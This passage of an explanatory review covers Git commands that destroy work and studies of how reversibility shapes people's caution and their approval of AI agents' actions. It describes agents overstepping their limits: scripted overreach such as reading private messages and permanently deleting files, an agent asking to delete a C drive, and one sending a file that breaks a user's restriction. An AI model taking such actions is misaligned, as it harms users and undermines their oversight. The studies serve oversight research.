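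The check works only if Tom has seen everything his copy has fetched. In 2017, the code editor Visual Studio Code fetched automatically every three minutes by default. McCutchen (2017) complained about this to Git's developers in a message titled *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*. If Tom's editor fetches C while he is working, his record of the remote moves to C, the check passes, and his force-push drops a commit he has never seen. Git's manual for *push* describes the protection as "trivially defeated" in this situation.

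Another option, *--force-if-includes*, closes this gap by also checking whether Tom has brought C into his own branch, for example by pulling it.

| Tom's command | If nothing has fetched C | If his editor has fetched C |
|---|---|---|
| *--force* | Drops C | Drops C |
| *--force-with-lease* | Refuses | Drops C |
| *--force-with-lease --force-if-includes* | Refuses | Refuses |

Neither check tests whether Tom has understood C or wants to keep it. He could pull it, remove it from his branch by mistake, and then force-push successfully. But the automatic fetch that defeats the first check also downloads C to Tom's computer, so C can be recovered from one more copy.

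### Commands that destroy uncommitted work

Force-pushing drops commits, which Git has stored. Developers can lose more from commands that affect work they haven't committed yet.

*git reset* moves a branch to another commit. *Git-Assistant* (2026), a paper on a tool that plans Git commands, explains that the command can either keep or discard the changes in a developer's files. The *--hard* option discards them. Suppose Tom makes a commit, spends the morning on further edits, and then decides that the commit was a mistake. He runs *git reset --hard* to return to the previous commit. He can recover the commit he undid through the reflog for weeks, but Git has no copy of the morning's edits.

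*git clean* deletes new files that the developer has never added to Git, although its name suggests tidying up. It doesn't move them to the trash. New files are unknown to the system until someone adds them, as Church, Söderberg and Elango (2014) note in *A Case of Computational Thinking*, so Git can't restore them. By default, the command requires an extra option such as *--force* before it deletes anything.

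Before committing an edited file, a developer "stages" it with *git add*, which stores a copy of its contents. That copy can survive a hard reset, but finding it takes some effort because the reflog doesn't list it.

| Tom's work | After *git reset --hard* | After *git clean* |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Recoverable through the reflog | Unaffected |
| Staged but not committed | Perhaps recoverable from Git's stored data | Unaffected |
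| Edits to an existing file, not staged | Git can't recover them | Unaffected |
| A new file, never added | Usually unaffected | Git can't recover it |

Tom may still be able to recover his work without Git. If the file is open in an editor, he may be able to undo the change and save it again. A backup program might also have copied the file an hour ago.

Evans (2023), in *Confusing git terminology*, calls the hard reset a "very dangerous operation". The danger of *git checkout* is less obvious from its name. The command switches branches when given a branch name, but discards a file's unstaged changes when given a file name. Git's developers have split these functions into two commands.

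General reassurances about Git tend to leave out uncommitted work. Atlassian's guide to recovering from mistakes, *git titanium armor recovering from various disasters*, describes readers' code as "always preserved", which is true only of code that Git has stored. A developer who relies on Git while supervising an AI agent could unexpectedly lose the latest work if the agent runs a hard reset before anyone has committed it.

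### Why do developers leave work uncommitted?

In *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git*, Perez De Rosso and Jackson (2016) looked for places where Git's concepts fail to match what people need, and found that a commit has two conflicting purposes. Developers use commits to save their work in case something goes wrong, which is a reason to commit often. They also use them to group related changes, which is a reason to wait until the whole change is finished. Someone who likes tidy commits may therefore have hours of uncommitted work when they run a hard reset.

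The two authors also built Gitless, a simpler version of Git, and asked 11 people to do the same kinds of tasks with both. Ten considered themselves regular Git users and one an expert. The last task was to undo an unpushed commit, as if it had never existed, and then make and push a different one.

Seven of the 11 succeeded with Git and nine with Gitless. Of the four who failed with Git, two skipped steps. The other two ended up in what Git calls a "detached HEAD" state, with a new commit that didn't belong to any branch. Someone who switches to another branch from this state can easily lose track of the commit, and Git may eventually delete it.

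This tests whether people can undo something when told to, with the manual and the web available. It doesn't show what they would have believed if they had made the mistake at work. A participant could fail despite knowing that the commit was reversible, or succeed after learning it from a search a minute earlier.

### Do experienced developers trust Git?

Church and colleagues found that understanding Git doesn't necessarily make people confident in it. They interviewed five engineers at Google who used various version control systems, and observed a team at the software company Autodesk for nine months after it moved to Git. People in both groups could explain clearly how their system worked, but some still talked about the "fear of losing everything" and commands that "you'd be insane to run" without first copying all their files.

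The paper attributes this fear partly to "hidden dependencies", connections between parts of the system that users can't see. For example, *git status* can report that a branch is "up-to-date" when it is hundreds of commits behind the remote, because Git compares the branch with its last record of the remote, which may be old. In the earlier example, Tom could have seen this message just before making D and concluded that Priya had done nothing.

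Some users work around this. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020), a study of the shortcuts people define for commands, includes one that updates Git's record of the remote before running *git status*. Whoever wrote the shortcut evidently understood the problem, but people without one may understand it too.

We can't tell from the engineers' fear whether they underestimated reversibility, because Church and colleagues didn't ask them whether particular commands could be undone. Copying files first is also sensible if some of the files are new or uncommitted. The engineers may have known that a mistake could be reversed but dreaded the work. Repairs at Autodesk took anything from several hours to, in one case, a full day spent removing unwanted information from the project's history.

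Several people on the team repeatedly repaired their copies by cloning the whole project again, which could have made recovery harder. If they deleted the old copy, they also deleted its reflog and any commits they hadn't pushed.

### Has anyone tested what developers think they can recover?

None of these studies asked developers whether they could recover a particular commit or file and then checked the answer. Other research on Git mostly covers vocabulary or the questions people ask online.

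For *Some Git poll results*, Evans (2024) polled followers on the social network Mastodon about Git. In one poll, 14% had "literally no idea" what HEAD meant (Git's name for the developer's current position, normally a branch). Evans calls the polls "highly unscientific", since the followers don't represent all Git users. Another poll asked whether people had lost work because of a Git problem in the last year or two. Even a representative survey with this question wouldn't show what people believe about recovery, because some may have given up on work that was still in their reflog.

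For *A data model for Git (and other docs updates)* (2026), Evans asked volunteers to read Git's manual and point out anything confusing. About 80 responded, most with at least five to ten years of Git experience, and the terms they said they didn't understand included "reference" and "upstream". This was a good way to improve the manual, but it can't show how common these problems are, because the volunteers were asked to look for them. A developer who can't define "reference" might also still know how to rescue a commit.

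Forum questions have a similar limitation. People who already know an answer don't ask, so the number of questions doesn't measure what share of developers are wrong. Someone who asks how to recover a commit also presumably suspects that it's possible. Perez De Rosso and Jackson examined roughly 2,400 popular Git questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and matched 41 of them to the design problems they had identified. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also used the site for a large study, *Do Developers Really Know How to Use Git Commands?* A question about fixing a detached HEAD had almost 398,000 views, but some of those were probably from people who just wanted to look up the command again.

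*WatChat* (2024) describes a program that uses the commands a user typed to work out what they may have misunderstood. In one scenario, a user creates a branch called *my-changes* with *git branch*, deletes a log file and commits the deletion. They then switch to *main*, expecting to find the file there, but it's gone. *git branch* creates a branch without switching to it, so the user had deleted the file on *main*. The file is still on *my-changes*, but the user has no reason to look there.

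The scenario is invented, but people do make this kind of mistake. In the comparison of Git and Gitless, four of the 11 participants created a branch in Gitless and never switched to it, probably because they assumed that creating a branch also switched to it.

The clearest cases of underestimating reversibility are anecdotes. *What do you do when you git reset too hard* (One More Line, 2025) is by a developer who wishes someone had shown them the reflog when they were learning Git. Saidi (*Some things are never truly lost*, 2026) had always believed that a rebase consumed the original commits, and learned otherwise while recovering two weeks of deleted work.

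Saidi now concludes that almost every Git operation that looks destructive leaves the content intact. That is a good rule for committed work, at least until the reflog entries expire. But a developer who applied it to all of Git could run a hard reset on two weeks of uncommitted edits, expecting to recover them from the reflog, which doesn't record uncommitted changes.

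## Does believing that an action can be undone change how people act?

A developer who trusts the reflog too much may be careless with a hard reset. Designers generally assume that people experiment more when they think they can undo their actions and take more care when they think they can't. Several experiments support part of this assumption, but they mostly involve people who were right about what they could undo.

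### What designers assume

In the textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, Dix, Finlay and colleagues argue that reversible actions let users explore "without severe penalties". For example, people using a word processor can try out fonts and margins because they can easily go back. They also warn that users may start to care more about how a document looks than what it says. In *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model*, Choudhary and Dewan also describe undo as a way to explore alternatives. They think groups need it even more than individuals do, because one person's mistake can damage many people's work. Both are arguments about design, and neither comes with an experiment.

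According to the textbook's principle of commensurate effort, the harder an action is to undo, the harder it should be to do. If users can't easily recover deleted files, for instance, deleting a file should take more effort than renaming it. Many systems don't follow this principle. On Linux, typing *rm* and a file name takes no more effort than dragging the file to the trash.

In their paper on Microsoft Word, Dix and colleagues argue that if undo encourages people to explore and take more risks, they will also make more mistakes, some of which undo may not reverse. Even an undo that works 99% of the time will therefore lead to some permanent losses that users without undo would have avoided by being more careful.

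This doesn't mean that such an undo does more harm than good, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose someone without undo makes *m* serious mistakes a year and can't reverse any of them. With an undo that works 99% of the time, they would have to make more than 100*m* mistakes a year to end up with more permanent ones. With an undo that works only 80% of the time, they would have to make more than 5*m*. But this calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Someone who has used undo to rescue a hundred sentences might feel safe enough to overwrite the only copy of a report.

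### Do people plan more when undoing is costly?

In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) tested whether people plan more when their moves take more time or effort. In the first of three experiments, participants solved the slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces change places by sliding into a gap or jumping over each other. When the researchers made only the undo command less convenient to use, participants planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

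The second experiment used the eight-puzzle, in which people slide eight tiles around a three-by-three frame. This time the computer locked participants out for a while after every move. The delay also led to more planning and shorter solutions, and the results were the same in a third experiment, which used an office administration task.

Only the first experiment isolates the effect of making mistakes harder to undo, because the delays in the other two applied to good and bad moves alike. Shorter solutions don't necessarily mean fewer errors, because when undoing is easy, people may make a move just to see the result, expecting to take it back.

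O'Hara and Payne explain their results as a rational trade-off between thinking and acting. When moves are cheap, it's easiest to try one and look at the result. When they are expensive, it's better to work out the consequences first. A simple version of this trade-off applies to checking an action before taking it. Let *c* be the time the check takes, *p* the chance of a mistake without it, *q* the chance of a mistake with it, and *R* the time needed to recover from a mistake. Checking saves time on average if

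(*p* − *q*)*R* > *c*.

Suppose a ten-second check reduces the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2%. If recovery takes five seconds, the check saves an average of 0.4 seconds of recovery time and isn't worth making. If recovery takes ten minutes, it saves 48 seconds and is well worth making. People presumably don't do this calculation, but they may learn from experience to check more when recovery takes longer.

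A much older experiment suggests that delays help only up to a point. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) asked 20 people to solve a planning problem with JOSS, an early interactive computer system. Twelve had to wait after each set of results before they could continue. Those who waited five minutes did better work in less time than those who could use the computer freely. An eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users. With only 12 people divided between the delays, the experiment is weak evidence about which delay is best.

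The experiments with delays are the best evidence for commensurate effort, because they made the action itself harder. Extra effort might even protect people who don't realize an action is permanent, since a delay before a deletion still gives them time to think. But these experiments slowed down *every* move, whereas the principle calls for extra effort only when an action is hard to undo. They don't show whether people would notice that some actions take more effort and be more careful with those.

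### Do people plan less when they can undo?

*Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* comes closest to directly testing whether undo makes computer users less careful. Participants connected cities on a map using a limited budget for roads, either with or without the option to undo. Those who could undo planned less thoroughly at first, but they then improved their routes by taking back decisions, mostly errors, and ended up with better results than those who couldn't.

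Kim, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Undoing in human planning*, used a very similar task and also found undo beneficial. People undid moves more often after errors than after correct moves, and some used undo far more than others. Long pauses tended to come before a series of undos. Kim and colleagues conclude that people use undo both to correct errors and to explore other routes, which people can judge more easily after following them to the end. They also write that nobody had studied undoing in experiments on human planning, but this overlooks O'Hara and Payne's slide-jump puzzle.

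Making undo harder led to better solutions in the slide-jump puzzle, while letting people undo freely led to better results on the map, because the two tasks measured success differently. O'Hara and Payne counted the moves people made, so every detour made a solution longer. In the map task, the final route mattered, so a participant who had undone ten bad roads could do as well as one who had never built them.

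Planning less was therefore a sensible response to an undo button that worked. If the button had stopped working halfway through, participants would have been stuck with a route they had planned less carefully than people who never had the button did. Dix and colleagues worry about this situation, which neither map experiment tested.

Undo may also make people feel safer without improving their work. In *Just Undo It* (Rasch, Perzl and colleagues, 2024), 16 pairs of people had four minutes to stack blocks as high as possible in virtual reality. They tried the task with three kinds of undo and with none. With undo, people felt more successful but weren't necessarily so, and they said they weren't afraid of making mistakes. This fits the exploration argument, but it isn't a measurement of risk-taking. The researchers' own questionnaire covered things like control, frustration and enjoyment,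 but not risk.

An undo command can affect behaviour only if it restores something people care about. In *UndoPort* (2023), people moved around a virtual space by teleporting. They used undo about five times per target when it restored only their position, and about 0.5 times when it restored only the direction they were facing.

### Are people happier when they can change their minds?

The best-known experiments on reversible choices are about satisfaction. For *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught photography to 64 Harvard students. Each student took 12 photographs, printed two, and then had to give up one of the prints. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints within the next few days. She told the others that the choice was final and the print they gave up would be sent to England immediately.

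A few days later, some students reported how they felt about their print. Their preference for the print they had kept grew more when the choice was final than when they could swap (p = 0.03). Only one student who was offered a swap wanted it. The difference remained about a week later, when nobody could swap any more, but was then only marginally significant (p = 0.06). These results are based on the reports of about 25 students. Other students had instead predicted how they would feel, and they thought being able to swap would make no difference.

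One problem with this experiment is that the students knew whether their choice was final before they made it, and the experimenter told those with a final choice to take their time. Those students may have liked their prints more because they had chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert pointed this out but didn't measure how carefully anyone chose.

A second study avoided this problem. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and then chose between their third- and fourth-ranked posters. The experimenter waited until they had chosen to tell them whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.71 places higher than before, while those who could exchange it barely changed their ranking (−0.07 places). Again, students who were asked to predict their rankings expected no such difference.

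Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% chose the one that allowed exchanges, and 84% thought the average student would. Most people apparently want to be able to change their minds and don't realise that this could make them less satisfied. But the poster study was designed to rule out any effect on how people chose, so it can't show whether reversibility makes them careless.

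Later research has mostly tried to explain the drop in satisfaction. *Reversible decisions* (2013) found in three studies that after a final choice, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily. After a reversible choice, the opposite tended to happen. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) looked at the mental burden of leaving a decision open. These studies support the original finding, but they don't exactly repeat the photography course study.

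Whether reversibility lowers satisfaction depends on the person and the choice, so the review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* seems to overstate the evidence when it calls it unequivocal. In a study by Shiner, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, people who settle for a good enough option were happier with final choices, but people who search for the best one were happier with reversible choices. *Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) found that reversibility lowered satisfaction when people chose based on quality, which it contrasts with choices based on taste.

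One of these later papers, *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), does bear on carelessness. It suggests that reversible decisions make people relatively more concerned with preventing bad outcomes than with achieving good ones. If so, people who can still change a decision may watch for problems more closely after making it, even if they thought about it less beforehand.

### What happens when the belief is wrong?

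In the puzzle and map experiments, participants could learn what undo did by using it. Someone who wrongly expects to find a deleted file in the trash hasn't had that chance. To study the effect of beliefs alone, researchers need to change what people think they can undo without changing the system.

Gilbert and Ebert's photography study separated belief about reversibility from actual reversibility, though that wasn't their aim. Several weeks after students made a "final" choice between prints, they were offered the chance to get back the ones they had given up. Students who had believed the experimenter were therefore wrong to think they couldn't change their choice. This false belief alone was enough to change how much they liked a photograph, but it is unknown whether it also made them choose more carefully.

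Peer and Acquisti (2016), in *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information*, also varied what people were told. Some participants learned that they could later revise the personal information they gave, some learned that they couldn't, and a control group heard nothing about it. The first two groups both disclosed less than the control group. They found that people took any mention of reversibility as a sign that the information was sensitive. Telling people that an action is reversible can therefore make them more cautious, although earlier research on shopping found that return policies increase purchases.

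| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| O'Hara and Payne, first experiment | The cost of using undo | Planning and number of moves |
| *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* | Whether undo was available | Planning and final result |
| Gilbert and Ebert | What people heard about changing their choice | How much they liked what they chose |
| Peer and Acquisti | What people heard about revising their answers | How much they disclosed |

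None of these studies measured how carefully people acted when they were wrong about whether they could undo an action, so we can only infer the effect of overestimating reversibility. The inference is fairly good, because people can respond only to how hard they expect recovery to be. Until they try to recover something, people who wrongly expect it to be easy will probably check as little as people who rightly expect it. In the earlier example, someone who expects recovery to take five seconds would skip the ten-second check. If a mistake actually loses them ten hours of work, the check would have saved 48 minutes on average.

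The inference is weaker for people who aren't sure an action can be undone. Participants in the map task could see undo working, but someone who thinks "there's probably a backup" might check anyway. The stakes matter too, since a student may double-check before deleting a thesis even if they trust that they could recover it from the trash. Some people also check so little already that wrongly believing an action can be undone could hardly make them check less.

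Researchers could test this better by letting people practise with a working undo, then secretly disabling it and measuring how carefully they handle artificial files. Comparing them with people who know that undo is disabled would show the effect of the false belief. Because people would learn about undo through practice, researchers wouldn't have to mention reversibility, which Peer and Acquisti found was enough to make people cautious.

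People who underestimate how reversible an action is should hesitate more, just as participants in the puzzle experiments planned more when moves were harder to undo. The experiments provide less support for the idea that such people would also refuse harmless actions, because participants had to make moves to solve the puzzle, and thinking longer about a move isn't the same as refusing to make it.

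Someone who never restores a file from the trash may think it's gone, or may know it's still there. *Revisions and Regret* (Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, 2013) notes that people strongly resist changing their decisions, even though changing them often leads to better ones. The Association for Psychological Science's podcast episode *The Cost of Efficiency* describes a similar reluctance called "doubling-back aversion". In four studies, people often chose a less efficient strategy because retracing their steps would have made their earlier effort feel wasted. A writer might therefore keep struggling with a bad draft even though they know last week's better version is in the version history.

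A researcher could find out why someone hasn't recovered a file by showing them the restore button. People who thought the file was gone would probably click it, while those who dislike undoing their actions might still refuse.

A mistaken belief that an action can be undone may also be easier to correct than a mistaken belief that it can't. A person who relies on a trash folder that doesn't exist will find out the first time they need it, though by then they have lost the file. Someone who never looks for a deleted file because they think it's gone may never find out that they could have recovered it.

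## Do people withhold approval from an agent's action when it cannot be undone?

The puzzle and map experiments tested people making their own moves, so the care people take with moves that are hard to undo may not mean they would refuse an AI agent permission for an irreversible action. Three studies from 2026 are about people supervising agents, but only one recorded which actions people approved. The other two recorded what people said they wanted.

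How often people want an agent to ask for approval can differ a lot from how often they withhold it. Someone who cares about having the final say may want an agent to ask before sending any email, and then approve every email it shows them.

### Why did students want to be asked about an email?

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5, among other things, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

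| Task | Stakes | Researchers' label | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | Irreversible | 3.80 | 2.40 |

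The email stands out on both trust and the wish to be asked. The submission check had the highest stakes, yet people wanted to be asked about it least, the opposite of what we would expect if high stakes drove that wish. The differences between these two tasks are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 for trust and p < 0.001 for the wish to be asked). Pochampally and colleagues state in the heading for this result that irreversibility, not stakes, drives the withdrawal of trust.

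Their own labels contradict the heading. They classed both tasks as irreversible, so irreversibility can't explain why the ratings differ.

The submission check was arguably mislabeled as irreversible. The agent only identified the final version of the assignment and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before handing anything in. If the label is corrected, the email becomes the only irreversible action of the five, and people may indeed withhold approval from actions that cannot be undone. But the email was also the only action that reached another person, and perhaps the students would have felt the same about a message they could delete a minute later. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion and call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others separately while holding the stakes constant.

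The email task also differed in that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this afterwards, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, so the rating of 4.65 is partly a reaction to the missing preview. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused in case they wanted to add or remove something.

Surprise can't be the whole explanation, though. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent saved a file without mentioning it, yet the average rating for wanting to be asked was only 2.55. A student could delete an unwanted schedule. Something about the email therefore mattered besides the lack of notice, but it could equally have been that a professor was involved or that the email couldn't be unsent.

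Trust may also have fallen because the email wasn't very good. The students rated its success at 3.70, while the other four tasks scored at least 4.30. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second.

The students also knew that the email was going to a test account, where no professor would read it. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people would object more strongly if the email were real. That seems likely, but the students in this test were reacting only to the idea of an irreversible action.

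Nobody in this study could withhold approval, because the agent never asked for it. Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, so many would probably have approved it if they had seen it first.

### Are developers wary of deletion because it is final?

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether those views were widespread. The questions about permissions went only to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

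Of these 107 respondents, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. By contrast, 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only access.

Deletion was far from the firmest limit, however.

| What the agent asks for | Would never allow it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
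| Full administrative control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

People who care mainly about reversibility could reasonably answer this way, because deleted files are often recoverable but nobody can make an outsider forget a leaked document. People who care about privacy and never think about recovery would give the same answers, so we can't tell from the percentages which concern led to them.

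"Deleting files" is also a broad category. One respondent may have pictured an agent moving a file to the trash, and another an agent running *rm*, which skips the trash. The second may be more worried than the first even if both have the same attitude to irreversible actions.

In an interview, a developer the paper calls P12 described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which on most Windows computers holds the operating system and the user's files. When an agent wants to delete something, P12 asks why and, if there is a good reason, prefers to delete it personally. P12 also relies on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable.

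P12 expects to be able to recover from mistakes but is still cautious about deletion. These attitudes are compatible because restoring files takes time, and P12 may think of backups as protection against mistakes that get past the first check.

P12 may or may not be right to be confident about recovery. If the agent erased the whole drive, it would also erase the project's Git history and any backup on that drive. Salerno and colleagues were studying how people make permission decisions, so they had no reason to test P12's backups.

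In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This may be another sign that recovery matters, but isolation mainly limits what an agent can reach. An agent confined to one folder can still permanently destroy everything in it. How much that matters depends on whether the folder contains copies of test data or the only copy of a week's work.

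In their discussion, Salerno and colleagues write that participants consider whether an action can be undone, and they suggest showing this in approval prompts. The claim about participants is based on the interviews. None of the survey results they report is about reversibility, so the 69.2% figure doesn't show how many respondents had it in mind. They contrast deleting something easily restored with making an irreversible change to a system, but the example seems to be their own. It would be useful to ask about both cases in a survey.

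These are also self-reports. Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. "Less likely" could also describe a small difference. A developer who approves 99% of requests to read files and 95% of requests to delete them could truthfully say that they are less likely to allow deletion. Such high rates are plausible, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Approval out of habit would limit the effect of any belief about recovery.

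### What did people approve when the agent asked?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent. The agent sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and wrapped up the travel plans. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach actions, which went beyond what the user had asked for.

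Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In the first group, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. In the second, an AI model decided in advance which actions could run automatically, and 44 people decided on the other ten, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, 35 people first set their own rules for categories of action, such as deleting things or spending money.

The first two groups are the most useful here because everyone in them had to decide on the same seven overreach actions.

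| Overreach action | Approved when every action needed a decision | Approved when a model handled some actions |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
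| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) |

In the first group, the same number of people approved the permanent deletion, the travel insurance and letting the agent read private messages, even though travellers can sometimes cancel insurance for a refund and reading messages doesn't change them. People were most reluctant to approve the public post, which the user could delete later, though others might already have seen it.

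The word "permanently" had no apparent effect on approval, but the actions differ in too many other ways to rule one out. An old timesheet may be worth almost nothing to its owner, and the employer may have another copy. The permanence may have put some people off while the timesheet's low value reassured others, so that the two effects cancelled out. Perhaps only three people would have approved if the timesheet had been a family photo.

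The group is also so small that a substantial effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Suppose eight of the 12 people who approved the deletion also approved the insurance, and four other people approved only the insurance. The estimated difference between the two actions would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −16 to +16 percentage points.

The best comparison would be between permanently deleting the timesheet and moving it to the trash. One action in the script does use the trash, but on an obvious promotional email and as part of tidying the user had asked for. If more people approved that action, the reason could be the use of the trash, the worthless email or the user's request.

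Of 34 people, 30 approved the phone call to an airport, even though nobody could take it back and someone at the airport had to answer it. Most of them presumably thought it could do no harm. Irreversibility and visibility to others are therefore not enough to make people refuse an action when the stakes are very low.

The results for actions that the user had asked for support the same conclusion. These actions included three messages to other people: an RSVP, a note to a roommate and a meeting invitation. The first group approved 94.1% of all the actions asked for, which works out at 22 denials in 374 decisions. Even if all 22 denials were for these messages, the group approved 80 of the 102 requests to send one (78%). Like the students, they might have wanted the agent to ask before sending a message, but they usually approved when it did.

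The third group's results let us compare what people said directly with what they did. Before the simulated day began, everyone in the study read eight examples of actions an assistant might take, such as permanently deleting an old record the user hadn't asked it to touch. For each one, they said whether the assistant should do it automatically, ask first or never do it. People in the third group then set a rule for each category, and 29 of the 35 chose "ask" for deletion.

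During the day, members of this group approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach actions that matched an example they had earlier answered with "never". Seventeen of the 35 people did this at least once. These figures cover all kinds of overreach, not just deletion, and Yan can't say why people changed their minds. They may have found the particular case more acceptable than the general description, or cared less because no real records could be lost in the simulation. Either way, a survey answer of "never" doesn't reliably predict what someone will do when a prompt appears.

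People in the third group were also more willing to approve the timesheet deletion, with 17 of 29 allowing it. This isn't a fair comparison with the other groups, because only people who had chosen "ask" saw the prompt. Anyone determined to prevent deletions could have chosen "never" and so would not have been counted.

The groups also differed in how people were recruited. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the third group alone, and these later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. When Yan repeated the main analysis without them, the third group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the first group, similar to the 20.1 points in the full sample. The extra recruitment doesn't affect the comparison between the timesheet and the other actions in the first group.

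### Has anyone compared people's beliefs with what they approved?

None of these three studies checked people's beliefs about reversibility against what the system could undo and then tested whether people with wrong beliefs made different decisions. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how well they understood what agents do, and 73.0% claimed full understanding, but nobody tested them. Yan's participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed, which also measures confidence. No published study seems to compare beliefs, facts and approvals in this way, though a few make part of the comparison.

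The study closest to this question is about shopping. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) wrote descriptions of purchases that an agent might make and changed one detail at a time, such as whether the buyer could return the item. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do, from not buying, through asking first, to buying automatically.

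Each change markedly affected the answers. People disagreed a lot overall, but they agreed more about reversibility than about price or how well the item suited the shopper. The product and the shopper's request stayed the same, so this is better evidence than the email ratings or the deletion survey that reversibility itself matters.

But this is still evidence about preferences. A shopper who chose "ask first" might have approved the purchase, and people often wanted to be asked even when every detail was favourable. In those cases, 37 of 63 answers did not allow automatic purchase. Shimizu and colleagues also told people the return policy, whereas in real life someone might wrongly assume that the shop accepts returns.

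An action's reversibility is hard to change without changing something else. Pochampally (2026) tried to do this in *DelegationBench*, using pairs of short scenarios that test whether AI models know when to ask permission. In one pair, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, in one version and deleting it permanently in the other. Twelve pairs were meant to vary only reversibility and another 12 only stakes, but a later review found that 13 of the 24 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Three computer science students judged what the agent should do in each scenario, but they weren't approving actions on their own files.

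A study on a different kind of mistake shows how researchers could measure understanding and approval together. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had set earlier. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The prompt looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient.

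| Type of prompt | Understood the situation | Approved unsafe actions | Approved legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 57.1% | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| With exact details of the action | 67.9% | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) |
| With the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 76.7% | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) |
| With the same facts organised around the consequence | 81.7% | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |

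The prompts that people understood better also led to fewer unsafe approvals. This is consistent with misunderstanding causing bad approvals, but the results are averages for each prompt, so they don't show that the people who misunderstood a particular request were the ones who approved it. Better prompts may also have made people more suspicious in general, since approval of legitimate actions fell slightly too. The study tested whether people understood what the agent was about to do, not whether they could reverse it.

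### How could an experiment link belief to approval?

A simple model shows what such an experiment would be looking for. Let *B* be the benefit of letting the agent go ahead and *p* the chance that the action is a mistake. If it is, the user loses *L* if recovery is impossible, or spends *R* on recovery if it is possible. Let *b* be how likely the user thinks recovery is. A user who weighs these up would approve the action if

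*B* > *p*[*bR* + (1 − *b*)*L*].

Suppose an agent needs approval to delete a file. Deleting it would save the user $2 worth of time, but there is a 10% chance that the user needs the file. Restoring it would take $1 worth of their time, and losing it forever would cost them $50. A user who is 90% sure they could restore the file expects to lose $0.59 on average, which is less than the $2 saved, so they approve. A user who thinks they have only a 10% chance of restoring it expects to lose $4.51, so they refuse.

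Which of them is right depends on the system. If recovery is impossible, the risk costs $5 on average, and the first person approved a bad deal because they overestimated the chance of recovery. If recovery is certain, the risk costs only $0.10, and the second person refused a good deal. People don't do these sums when a prompt appears, but if beliefs about recovery matter at all, approval should rise with *b*.

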